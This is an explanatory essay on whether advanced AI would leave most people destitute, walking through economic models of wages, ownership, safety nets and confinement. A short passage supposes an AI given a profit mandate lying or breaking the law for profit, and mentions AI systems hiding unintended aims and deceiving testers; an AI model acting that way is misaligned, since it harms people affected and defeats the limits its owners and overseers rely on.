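# Would advanced AI leave most people destitute? Wages, ownership, profit-seeking AI, safety nets and confinement

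## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all or nearly all of the work people are now paid to do, including physical work, which it would do through machines. Several companies are trying to build it. Economists, AI researchers and essayists disagree about what would happen to people who live on their wages if those companies succeeded. Some argue that most people would lose their income, then their bargaining power, and perhaps eventually their freedom, and that this could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked.

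The fear is older than today's AI systems. Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) describes a country that has no use for most of its workers. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, made the case in terms of who needs whom in a market economy. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compared AI with oil in countries that depend on oil income. At the end of that year, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, discussed who would own the machines. In San Francisco the idea is called the "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote about it in the New York Times and again in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, and reported that most people she knew in the AI industry thought the median person was in trouble. The word "underclass" can mislead. As City Journal's *How AI Will Create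 a "Permanent Underclass"* points out, American writers of the 1980s used it for people who lived on welfare although they could work, and associated it with crime and drug abuse. In its new sense it covers anyone whose work nobody wants to buy.

### Why obedient AI is enough

Many warnings about AI concern systems that acquire aims their developers never intended, hide them, and take power for themselves. Researchers call the effort to prevent this "alignment". Suppose it succeeds completely. A firm tells its AI to run a warehouse at the lowest cost, and the AI does so without needing anyone to pick and pack. The AI has done what the firm wanted, but the workers have lost their jobs. If the same thing happens in every warehouse, office and hospital, they will have nowhere else to work.

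Better alignment would therefore not solve this problem and might make it worse, since a clerk or a soldier can refuse an order and a perfectly obedient machine would not. The relevant evidence also differs, because someone worried about AI seizing power will want to know whether models deceive their testers, while someone worried about destitution has to look at wages, property and the behaviour of governments. The two fears overlap in the case where a company gives an AI system a profit mandate, an instruction that its main goal is the company's profit. The system might then lie or break the law because doing so is profitable, following its main instruction while ignoring limits that its owners took for granted.

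### The six premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all work. Tests of AI systems bear on this premise, and so do labour-market data and forecasts.

2. Wages then fall below what people need to live. Ability alone would not bring this about: a machine that can do a nurse's job for $500 an hour is no threat to the nurse's pay. The machines must also be cheap and plentiful. The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can produce everything people consume more cheaply than paid workers can. Economists test this premise with models, and the models disagree. Wages can drop below subsistence in Matthew Barnett's, while in Pascual Restrepo's they hold up even as work earns a vanishing share of all income.

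3. Most people own too little to live on instead. Here the evidence comes from models of saving and ownership. A good deal turns on the rate of return, because savings of $50,000 yield $2,000 a year at 4 per cent and $20,000 a year at 40 per cent.

4. The companies running the AI instruct it to pursue profit, which gives it no reason to support people who have neither wages nor property. Such people are not customers. Researchers have tested what profit mandates do by giving them to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or setting prices.

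5. Governments and safety nets do not make up the loss. A safety net is public support that people receive whether or not they work. Political arguments about why rulers provide for their people bear on this premise, as do trials of cash payments, estimates of what it would cost to support everyone, and the history of states that needed few workers.

6. Most people are therefore destitute, or live in confinement at the hands of whoever feeds them. Past cases of confining people without work are the main evidence for the second possibility, and fiction supplies the detailed pictures of it.

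Number 6 is the conclusion, but it does not follow from the other five alone. Destitution follows only if private gifts are also small and people shut out of the automated economy cannot feed themselves by working for one another. Confinement would also require someone with the force to hold large numbers of people in one place and a reason to do so. Having no reason to support people does not give an AI a reason to lock them up.

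A critic needs to refute only one step of the argument. City Journal disputes the step about wages, arguing that human wants have no limit, so workers who lose one task to a machine will find another. If that is right, the conclusion fails regardless of how much property most people own or what instructions companies give their AI. Sun disputes the step about government. She calls an underclass "a policy choice", which allows for wages to collapse and the state to step in. Either objection could be right even if the other is wrong.

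The defender has the harder job, because premises 1 to 5 must all hold. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, gives all five together about 33 per cent. Multiplying is only safe if the reader really does suppose the earlier premises true at each step, which is hard. For example, machines cheap enough to ruin wages would also make food cheap and national income enormous, so public support would take a smaller share of that income. But the same machines would make strikes useless, and strikes are one way workers have won public support in the past. It is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

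### Four outcomes

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between outcomes that would be very different for the person who suffers them, such as a translator who earns $40,000 a year.

Relative loss means falling behind others. If the translator's pay rises to $60,000 while chip factory owners' incomes rise a hundredfold, she is better off than before but much further behind them.

Wages are below subsistence when they do not buy the food and shelter a person needs to live. If AI translates so cheaply that nobody will pay a human translator more than $3 a day, her wages are below subsistence, but she may still live comfortably on the rent from a second flat.

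Destitution is having too little to live on from wages, property, gifts and public support combined. The translator would be destitute if she had no flat to let, her relatives were as poor as she is, and the state paid her nothing.

Confinement means keeping a person in a place by force or threat, with or without food and housing. In *Manna*, the unemployed get free meals and a bed in a housing complex that they may not leave. If the translator lived there, she would be confined but not destitute.

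These outcomes can occur separately, and they have no single order of severity. A retired person earns no wage and may be rich, and a prisoner may eat better than a free beggar. Evidence for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for another. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to produce ever-growing inequality, but that is a relative loss, and showing that it would lead to hunger takes further argument. Even the "permanent underclass", in Sun's description quoted by City Journal, lives off "welfare scraps". That is bleak, but it falls short of destitution because it includes a safety net of a sort.

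### Wages, shares and the Gini coefficient

Four economic terms recur in the debate. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and five make 460. The fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves, although the average for all five is 92. In a competitive market, a baker's wage settles at the value of those 60 loaves (less the flour), because a bakery that paid more would lose money on the hire and one that paid less would lose the baker to a rival. Economists write this as w = ∂Y/∂L, where w is the wage, Y is output and L is labour.

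Machines can raise or lower wages. A better oven may raise pay by letting the fifth baker add 90 loaves instead of 60. A machine that bakes the same 60 loaves by itself for $10 a day caps a baker's pay at $10 a day, since no bakery will pay a person more for that work. Most machines so far have been more like the oven. Trammell and Patel make the same point with hammers. When there are too few hands to use them all, another pair of hands is worth much more than another hammer. Premise 2 depends on AI being more like the machine that bakes by itself.

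The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work (wL/Y), and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of productive property as profit, interest and rent. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose everyone in a country works, income per person is $80,000 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so average pay is $48,000. If income per person rises a hundredfold, to $8 million, while the labour share drops to 1 per cent, average pay rises by two-thirds, to $80,000. Whether workers can live on that depends on prices, especially the price of things that machines cannot make more of, such as land.

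The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is the average difference in income between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the average income. If one person in a group of ten has all the income, the coefficient is 0.9, and it gets closer to 1 as the group grows. Because the coefficient measures relative differences, it doesn't change if every income is multiplied by ten. It therefore can't show on its own whether the poorest people in a country have enough to eat.

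### What AI could do in late 2026

Evidence is arriving faster on premise 1 than on the other premises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon". Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, often 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, estimated that the best model's horizon in March 2025 was about 50 minutes. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person several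 working days. If that pace held, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years. Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

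The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. Faisal notes that METR's human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bigger question is whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its own index, real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections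 from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, a fixed gap of that size would amount to a delay of only about a year and a half, so Naam's stronger objection is that the gap has been widening. All of this evidence concerns work at a computer, but premise 1 also covers physical jobs such as laying bricks and bathing patients.

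## Economic models of wages under full automation

Premise 2 holds that if machines can do every job people are paid to do, wages will fall below what people need to live. Trammell points out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly shrinks the labour share. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so the first effect raises it and the second lowers it. If the labour share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, a hundredfold rise in output per worker would still raise the average wage, but a twentyfold rise would leave it two-thirds lower.

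### Why wages can go either way

Trammell writes output as Y = F(AK, BL), where K is capital (equipment such as computers and robots), L is labour, and A and B measure how productive technology makes each of them. AK is therefore "effective capital". At present, capital and labour are gross complements. If the number of workers stayed fixed while the number of machines kept growing, output would approach a ceiling, because a factory produces very little with hardly anyone to run it. Under full automation, capital and labour become gross substitutes, so output can grow with capital alone.

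Wages depend partly on how closely machines substitute for people and partly on returns to scale, or how output responds when all the inputs that can expand grow together. Three of Trammell's production functions show how much these assumptions matter. In each row below, B and L are 1, and effective capital rises from 0 to 99.

| Production function | Assumptions | Output | Wage | Final labour share |
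|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = AK + BL | Perfect substitutes, constant returns | 1 to 100 | stays at 1 | 1% |
| Y = √(AK + BL) | Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | 1 to 10 | 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Y = (√AK + √BL)² | Imperfect substitutes, constant returns | 1 to 119.9 | 1 to 10.95 | 9.1% |

In the first economy a robot does exactly what a person does, and each adds one unit of output however many others there are. In the second, robots and people crowd each other, as they would if they all needed the same fixed stock of land. The wage is 1/(2√(AK + BL)), which falls tenfold as the total under the root goes from 1 to 100. In the third, people still do something a little different from what machines do, so each new machine makes a worker slightly more useful. Wages rise almost elevenfold even though workers end up with only a small part of the total. (With increasing returns, where a bigger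 economy is a more productive one, wages rise even if robots replace people perfectly.)

Trammell disputes the common argument that wages must fall because a robot could do a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Under constant returns, Trammell argues, the kilowatt-hour would become expensive because it could produce so many valuable things. A large supply of robots in a single trade does lower pay in that trade, but wages would fall this way across the whole economy only if something were in short supply for everyone, a premise the argument usually omits. Trammell considers constant returns a fair approximation today, since natural resources take only a small share of income, but only for economies not too far from the present one. Full automation might well produce an economy that is very different.

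A constant wage could also be high or low. In another of Trammell's examples, capital can serve either as equipment or as robots that do the work of people. If equipment and work each have an exponent of one-half in the production function, the wage settles at ½√c, where c is the amount of effective capital needed to build a robot equal to one worker. Nobody yet knows what c will be, but the wage would be 5 if a robot takes 100 units and 1 if it takes 4.

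These figures assume that all workers are alike. Suppose instead that there are two groups of workers, that nobody can switch groups, and that machines replace the first group imperfectly and the second perfectly. With the same numbers as in the table, the first group's pay rises to 10.95 and the second group's stays at 1.

### When robots outbid workers for tools

Unless all capital is alike, more or better capital can lower wages even when returns to scale are constant and machines replace people only imperfectly. Trammell finds that people trained in economics often mistakenly rule this out. People without that training tend to forget about returns to scale.

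Suppose there are two ways of producing things, one with capital alone and one with capital and people together:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

Here z is the fraction of capital that serves as tools for workers, and A now applies only to the capital that works by itself. Owners move their capital to wherever it earns more, until it earns the same in both uses. Suppose α is one-half and B, L and K are all 1. When A is 0.5, all the capital goes to workers, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. If A rises to 5, a unit of capital can earn 5 without any people, so a worker who kept all her tools would produce 1 and owe 5 in rent. Instead she rents a hundredth of the tools, produces 0.1, pays half of it in rent and keeps 0.05. Total output has risen about fivefold, while her wage has fallen by 90 per cent.

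More saving does not raise her wage, which in this example is B/4A whatever the size of the capital stock, because every extra machine goes to the sector that employs no people. Her wage holds steady only if the technology that helps workers (B) improves as fast as the technology that operates without them (A). If she had owned that single unit of capital, though, she could have rented it out for ten times her old wage.

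### Wages set by the cost of compute

The best-known argument that average wages would hold up comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI systems can do any kind of work given enough compute, meaning computing resources plus the energy and machines needed for physical tasks. He also assumes that compute grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

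X = L + Q/c

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute that goes into it, and c is the compute needed to do one person's work. (Restrepo's own symbol is α.) If replacing one bookkeeper takes 10 units of compute, three bookkeepers and 50 units of compute do the work of eight bookkeepers.

Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential to continued economic growth, and if the amount of it doesn't expand, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

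In his model AI eventually does all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Imagine that AI did every bottleneck task except nursing. Compute would pile up everywhere else while the supply of nursing stayed fixed, and at some point moving compute into nursing would add more to output than any other use of it. Once this has happened to every bottleneck, a nurse is valuable because she frees up the compute that would otherwise do her job. Labour and compute, which used to multiply each other, now simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

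Y = v(Q + Σ cL)

where v is the output from one more unit of compute and the sum runs over all workers. A worker who saves c units of compute earns v × c. If she can do several tasks, she earns most in the one that takes machines the most compute. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would replace them.

The labour share then tends to zero as compute grows. If all workers together save 100 units of compute and the economy has 9,900 units, labour gets 1 per cent of income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, the wages of eight billion people would total less than one part in 10²⁵ of all income.

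But average wages need not fall. Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way. With constant returns, they would produce as much per head as before and could pay themselves the old average wage. Output in the rest of the economy would fall by the amount they had been earning there. In an efficient market, the move cannot raise total output, so they must earn at least the old average wage in the AI economy.

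This guarantee covers workers as a group, and individuals can do far worse. Suppose an economy has equal numbers of clerks and nurses, who cannot do each other's jobs, and output is the square root of the product of clerical work and nursing. Before AI, everyone earns 0.5. Suppose also that it takes 1 unit of compute to replace a clerk and 100 units to replace a nurse. Once compute is plentiful, each nurse earns 5 and each clerk earns 0.05 under Restrepo's formula. The average wage has risen fivefold, but half of the workers have lost 90 per cent of their pay. The clerks lose out because replacing them takes much less compute than replacing nurses. If better software halved the compute needed for both jobs, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and neither wage would change.

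The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, AI takes over tasks gradually, workers move to other tasks and total wages rise throughout. If compute is abundant and the limit is know-how, each advance can automate a task all at once. Wages then jump up and down, and when the last task in an occupation is automated, pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to do the job.

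The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would benefit. They point out that his comparison starts from a world without any automation, whereas today's workers already live with partial automation and may gain much less from the rest, or lose. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also question the assumption of constant returns, because materials such as rare earth minerals may stay scarce and because people buy different things as they get richer. Finally, they question Restrepo's assumption that workers would receive their marginal product, because shareholders of AI firms might acquire enough political power to pay them less.

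Restrepo concedes the point about scarce materials. If production needs another input that is in limited supply, the zone without AI has to compete for it and the proof fails. In Trammell's example, where capital has two uses, a zone that had to rent its tools at the new price would go bankrupt. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", although many workers own no land.

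Thompson and colleagues also think compute may grow too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, and they cite an estimate that for many visual tasks, people would remain cheaper than machines for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Some of their evidence has quickly become outdated. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16 per cent when they wrote, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

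### A threshold before full automation

Wages might collapse while there are still jobs that only people can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model all work as tiny tasks that require different amounts of computing. Machines can do the simpler tasks at first and more complex ones over time. The tasks are complements, so output needs some of each.

As long as machines are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do, people work only on the remaining tasks and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. With K units of capital and L workers, this ends when the automated fraction of tasks reaches (K/L)/(1 + K/L). If there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 400 units of capital, the threshold is 80 per cent. At that point, each of the 80 automated tasks gets 5 units of capital and each of the other 20 gets 5 workers. If machines become able to do one more task,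 there are too many workers for the tasks that are left. Some then take tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a unit of capital earns.

Early automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, and later automation lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In one example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages climb steeply until more than 80 per cent of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85 per cent. Building more capital raises the share of tasks that can be automated before wages fall, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

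Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race. If machines take over a constant small fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising, roughly in line with output growth of 2 per cent a year. If full automation arrives in 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it arrives in 5 years, they collapse after about 3. In the last simulation, an initial burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again.

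"Collapse" is a strong word for the fall in wages in these simulations. The parameters imply that wages fall from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5. If 1.4 stands for $48,000 a year, workers would end up with about $17,000. That would be a disastrous loss, especially with the economy growing at 18 per cent a year, but people could survive on it.

Trammell argues that a calculation like this can't determine where wages would settle. As he describes the method, Korinek and Suh fit a production function to the present economy using two parameters, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for the weight of capital. They then raise the first until replacement is perfect and keep the second fixed. The data don't require this choice. Holding some other combination of the two constant would fit today's economy equally well and give an arbitrarily different wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek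 confirmed the choice had no particular justification. The 2024 paper has a similar gap, since it assumes that a unit of capital does exactly as much of any automated task as one worker does. The objection undermines the $17,000 figure but doesn't affect the threshold.

### Land, energy and the long run

For wages to fall below subsistence rather than merely fall, most models need something scarce that investment cannot produce more of. Barnett (2025), in an essay for Epoch AI, builds his case on this. He adds land, W, to a standard production function:

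Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Output would double if land, workers and machines all doubled, but it would grow by less if land stayed fixed, because the extra workers and machines would have to share it. If labour (human and artificial) and capital both grow n-fold on the same land, wages fall to n^(−c) times their original level.

Whether that is alarming depends on c. Korinek and Suh use 0.1 for fixed resources in one of their simulations. At that value, a hundredfold increase in the economy's workers and machines lowers wages by 37 per cent, and technology would have to improve by about 60 per cent to make up for it. To bring a wage of $48,000 a year down to $1,200, workers and machines would have to increase by a factor of about 10¹⁶. If c is 0.3, a factor of about 220,000 is enough. Trammell worries less about decreasing returns than Barnett does, mainly because he sees a small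 share of income going to natural resources now. But the formula holds that share constant. If nothing can replace the land or energy that machines use, the owners of those resources will collect a growing share and wages will fall sooner.

Innovation, however, can raise wages. Barnett accepts that AI researchers could raise productivity fast enough to keep wages growing for many years, and Korinek and Suh find that automated research can lift wages without limit when nothing else is scarce. When they leave out research and add a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always require people. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks innovation must end. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving,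 each additional machine makes land scarcer, with no productivity growth to offset it.

Poor farming societies went through something similar before the Industrial Revolution, but hunger put a floor under their wages. When pay dropped below subsistence, people died, workers became scarce and pay recovered. If machines can do all the work, the floor is the cost of running a machine. If a machine can do a worker's job using a tenth of the land needed to feed her, competition can drive her wage down to a tenth of the price of her food. Her death would not raise anyone's pay, because another machine would take her place.

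Barnett also describes a way wages could fall faster. AI workers are software, and the world's computing power has been doubling every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental project. If labour grew a hundredfold with no new infrastructure, and a were 0.6, wages would fall by 84 per cent. He calls this version imprecise, since the same AI workers could build infrastructure and do research. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. He stresses that he is forecasting wages, not starvation, because people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

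### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that comparative advantage will always leave jobs for people. Two parties gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, provided that each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose a machine can do 100 translations or 20 massages in an hour, and a person can do 1 of either. The machine gives up five translations for every massage, while the person gives up only one, so she should give massages and leave translation to the machine.

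The argument is correct, but it implies very little about her pay. If machine translations cost 1 cent each, an hour of machine time is worth $1 and a machine can supply a massage for 5 cents, so she can charge no more than that. Specialising raises her earnings from 1 cent an hour to 5, which is a large gain from trade but too little to buy enough food. Barnett makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with wages at any level, however low. This also answers City Journal's claim that unlimited human wants will always create new work, since a job can exist without paying enough to feed the person who does it.

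The theorem compares trade with self-sufficiency. A person who owns a field and a plough can refuse a bad trade and grow potatoes instead, but someone who has to rent the field can't do this if the owners of data centres have bid the rent above what that person can pay.

Comparative advantage is still some reason to expect wages to rise. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Trammell notes that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. He thinks that in the most straightforward models, people would benefit from trading with machines in the same way. But trade also has costs. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that firms might design whole production lines around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways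 people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person doing a tenth of such a job could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product. A firm might then not want to employ her even if she worked for free.

### Work that customers want people to do

All of these models treat people and machines as different ways of getting the same thing, but sometimes customers are paying partly for the person. Few people would buy a ticket to watch robots play tennis, and the price of a concert partly reflects having human performers.

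Such preferences do not have to be strong to matter. Trammell's Forethought essay gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Nobody needs human services, and machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but each extra unit adds less. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what the last unit of each is worth to buyers, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Standard models miss this because they usually combine everything into a single "output" and assume that people divide their spending in the same way however rich they become.

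In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, crafts and other work whose value depends on who does it. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now because food became cheap and people spent the savings on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 per cent if a person made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI was involved.

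The experiment shows that some buyers care about human origin, at least in art, where one would most expect it. Imas observes that relational jobs employ nearly 50 million Americans, but most of those people do things that machines can't yet do, so the figure doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person. Restrepo doubts that many would when it mattered. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which society might reserve for people. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but in their simulation of a government that holds back automation to protect wages, the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

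Trammell himself thinks human services probably won't keep the labour share high. Other things will stay scarce too, including beaches, patents and clear flight paths for private jets. Some machine-made goods will stay valuable because people use them to compete, as armies and litigants do. Time is also limited, and an hour at a human concert is an hour not spent on something that machines may have made far more enjoyable. Most important, inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People today are vastly richer than that, but the entire arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and its wages less than 0.6 per cent.

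Imas replies that his claim is narrower. The labour share may fall, but he expects human work to remain a substantial part of the economy, at least in rich countries. In a comment under the essay, Trammell objected that what rich people buy today can't settle this, because the rich of the future will choose among goods that do not exist yet. The history of singers is a better guide than the spending of billionaires because it includes the effect of new inventions, though it comes from a world in which every other product also needed workers. Imas says economists lack the data to go further. They would have to ask customers, job by job, how much more they would pay to keep a person involved.

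For a typical worker, the total spent on human services matters less than who receives it. According to Forethought's essay, the labour share could stay well above zero because of a few top entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank as a share of GDP. Customers for human services also need an income, and if wages have collapsed elsewhere, most of them will be people who own capital.

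## Economic models of who owns the machines

If wages no longer bought food and shelter but the law still protected property, people would have to live on what they own. Premise 3 is that most people own too little to do so. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel draw on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. In his account, the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on it, so their fortunes outgrow everyone else's until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks them up. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

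### How saving by the rich used to raise wages

Trammell and Patel argue that capital has behaved like water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis has more water to sell and barely lowers the price. But if every owner keeps digging until the desert turns into a swamp, the price falls so far that they all earn less than before, and the people who buy water gain. Capital has followed this pattern, they argue, because machines were of little use without workers to run them.

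Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers. If firms then use less than 1 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is below 1 and capital and labour are gross complements. If the increase is greater than 1 per cent, the elasticity is above 1 and they are gross substitutes. The table shows what happens in each case when one worker's stock of machines rises from 1 to 4.

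| | Complements: Y = KL/(K + L), elasticity ½ | Substitutes: Y = (√K + √L)², elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 to 0.8 | 4 to 9 |
| Return on each machine | 0.25 to 0.04 | 2 to 1.5 |
| Total income of owners | 0.25 to 0.16 | 2 to 6 |
| Wage | 0.25 to 0.64 | 2 to 3 |
| Capital share | 50% to 20% | 50% to 67% |

In the first economy, the owners quadruple their machines and lose a third of their income, while the worker's pay more than doubles. In the second, the owners' income triples and the worker's rises by half, so she earns more than before but less relative to the owners.

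Most of the evidence suggests that capital has not easily replaced labor in the real economy. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability between the two in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. They also point out that if machines had been able to replace workers all along, machines would already be building more machines, and each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when they had relatively little capital. Low substitutability would have made that share rise. Heavy regulation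 of capital in those years could explain the dip.

If robots needed no workers, adding more machines would no longer lower the return on each one, and this limit on inequality would disappear.

### How gaps in wealth would compound

In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income went to owners and every kind of property earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

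Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to go higher, because company shares should gain more from automation than other property, and fewer people own them. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of all household-owned public stock. The next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent held 6 per cent, and the bottom half held 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all. The Gini coefficient for these holdings is about 0.9, and ownership of private companies is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest 0.95, as an illustration rather than an estimate, for where the Gini coefficient for income might settle. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

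Even the figure of 0.95 is based on the assumption that everyone saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. A person's wealth grows at a yearly rate equal to her return times the fraction of it she reinvests. Suppose two sisters have $1 million each and earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests 80 per cent of her income and the other 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 16 and 8 per cent a year. After 30 years the first has $86 million and the second has $10 million. At a return of 5 per cent, they would have $3.2 million and $1.8 million. Higher returns therefore widen the gap that different saving rates create, although the sister who saves less still ends up ten times richer than she started when the return is 20 per cent.

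Returns also differ between investors, because young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing value of secret technology. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the technology is worth, and a company that published the details would give it away, but a large investor can send experts to inspect it.

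Trammell has since become more hopeful about small investors. He told Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably sell shares to the public before long, and that AI may reduce the paperwork that keeps other firms private. Imas added that a good deal depends on whether AI is like electricity, where most of the gains went to users, or like social media, where companies kept much of the gain. A fund that holds a little of every company will capture the benefits if AI is like electricity, but not if a few private companies keep them.

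In the past, large fortunes also shrank because newcomers built rival companies and heirs wasted their money. Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to take over the founding of companies, so the profits from new firms would go to people who already own capital. Heirs could still waste their inheritance, but they would have no way to earn it back, and the people who built the fortunes could use trusts to stop their descendants from spending them. Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only remedy, which the economist Brian Albrecht disputes.

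### What it takes to live on capital

A society can be very unequal without anyone being destitute. A country of 100 people might have an average income of $8 million a year. If the richest person gets 96 per cent of the total and the other 99 share the rest equally, they get about $323,000 each. If five people instead split all the income equally among themselves, the other 95 get nothing. The Gini coefficient is 0.95 in both cases.

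Whether someone would be destitute depends on how much property they own and what it earns. Someone who needs $16,000 a year must own $320,000 of property if the rate of return is 5 per cent, which few people on ordinary wages could save quickly. At 20 per cent, they need $80,000. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent, so fairly small savings might be enough. But someone who owns nothing would have no income from property, however high the rate of return or however fast the economy grows.

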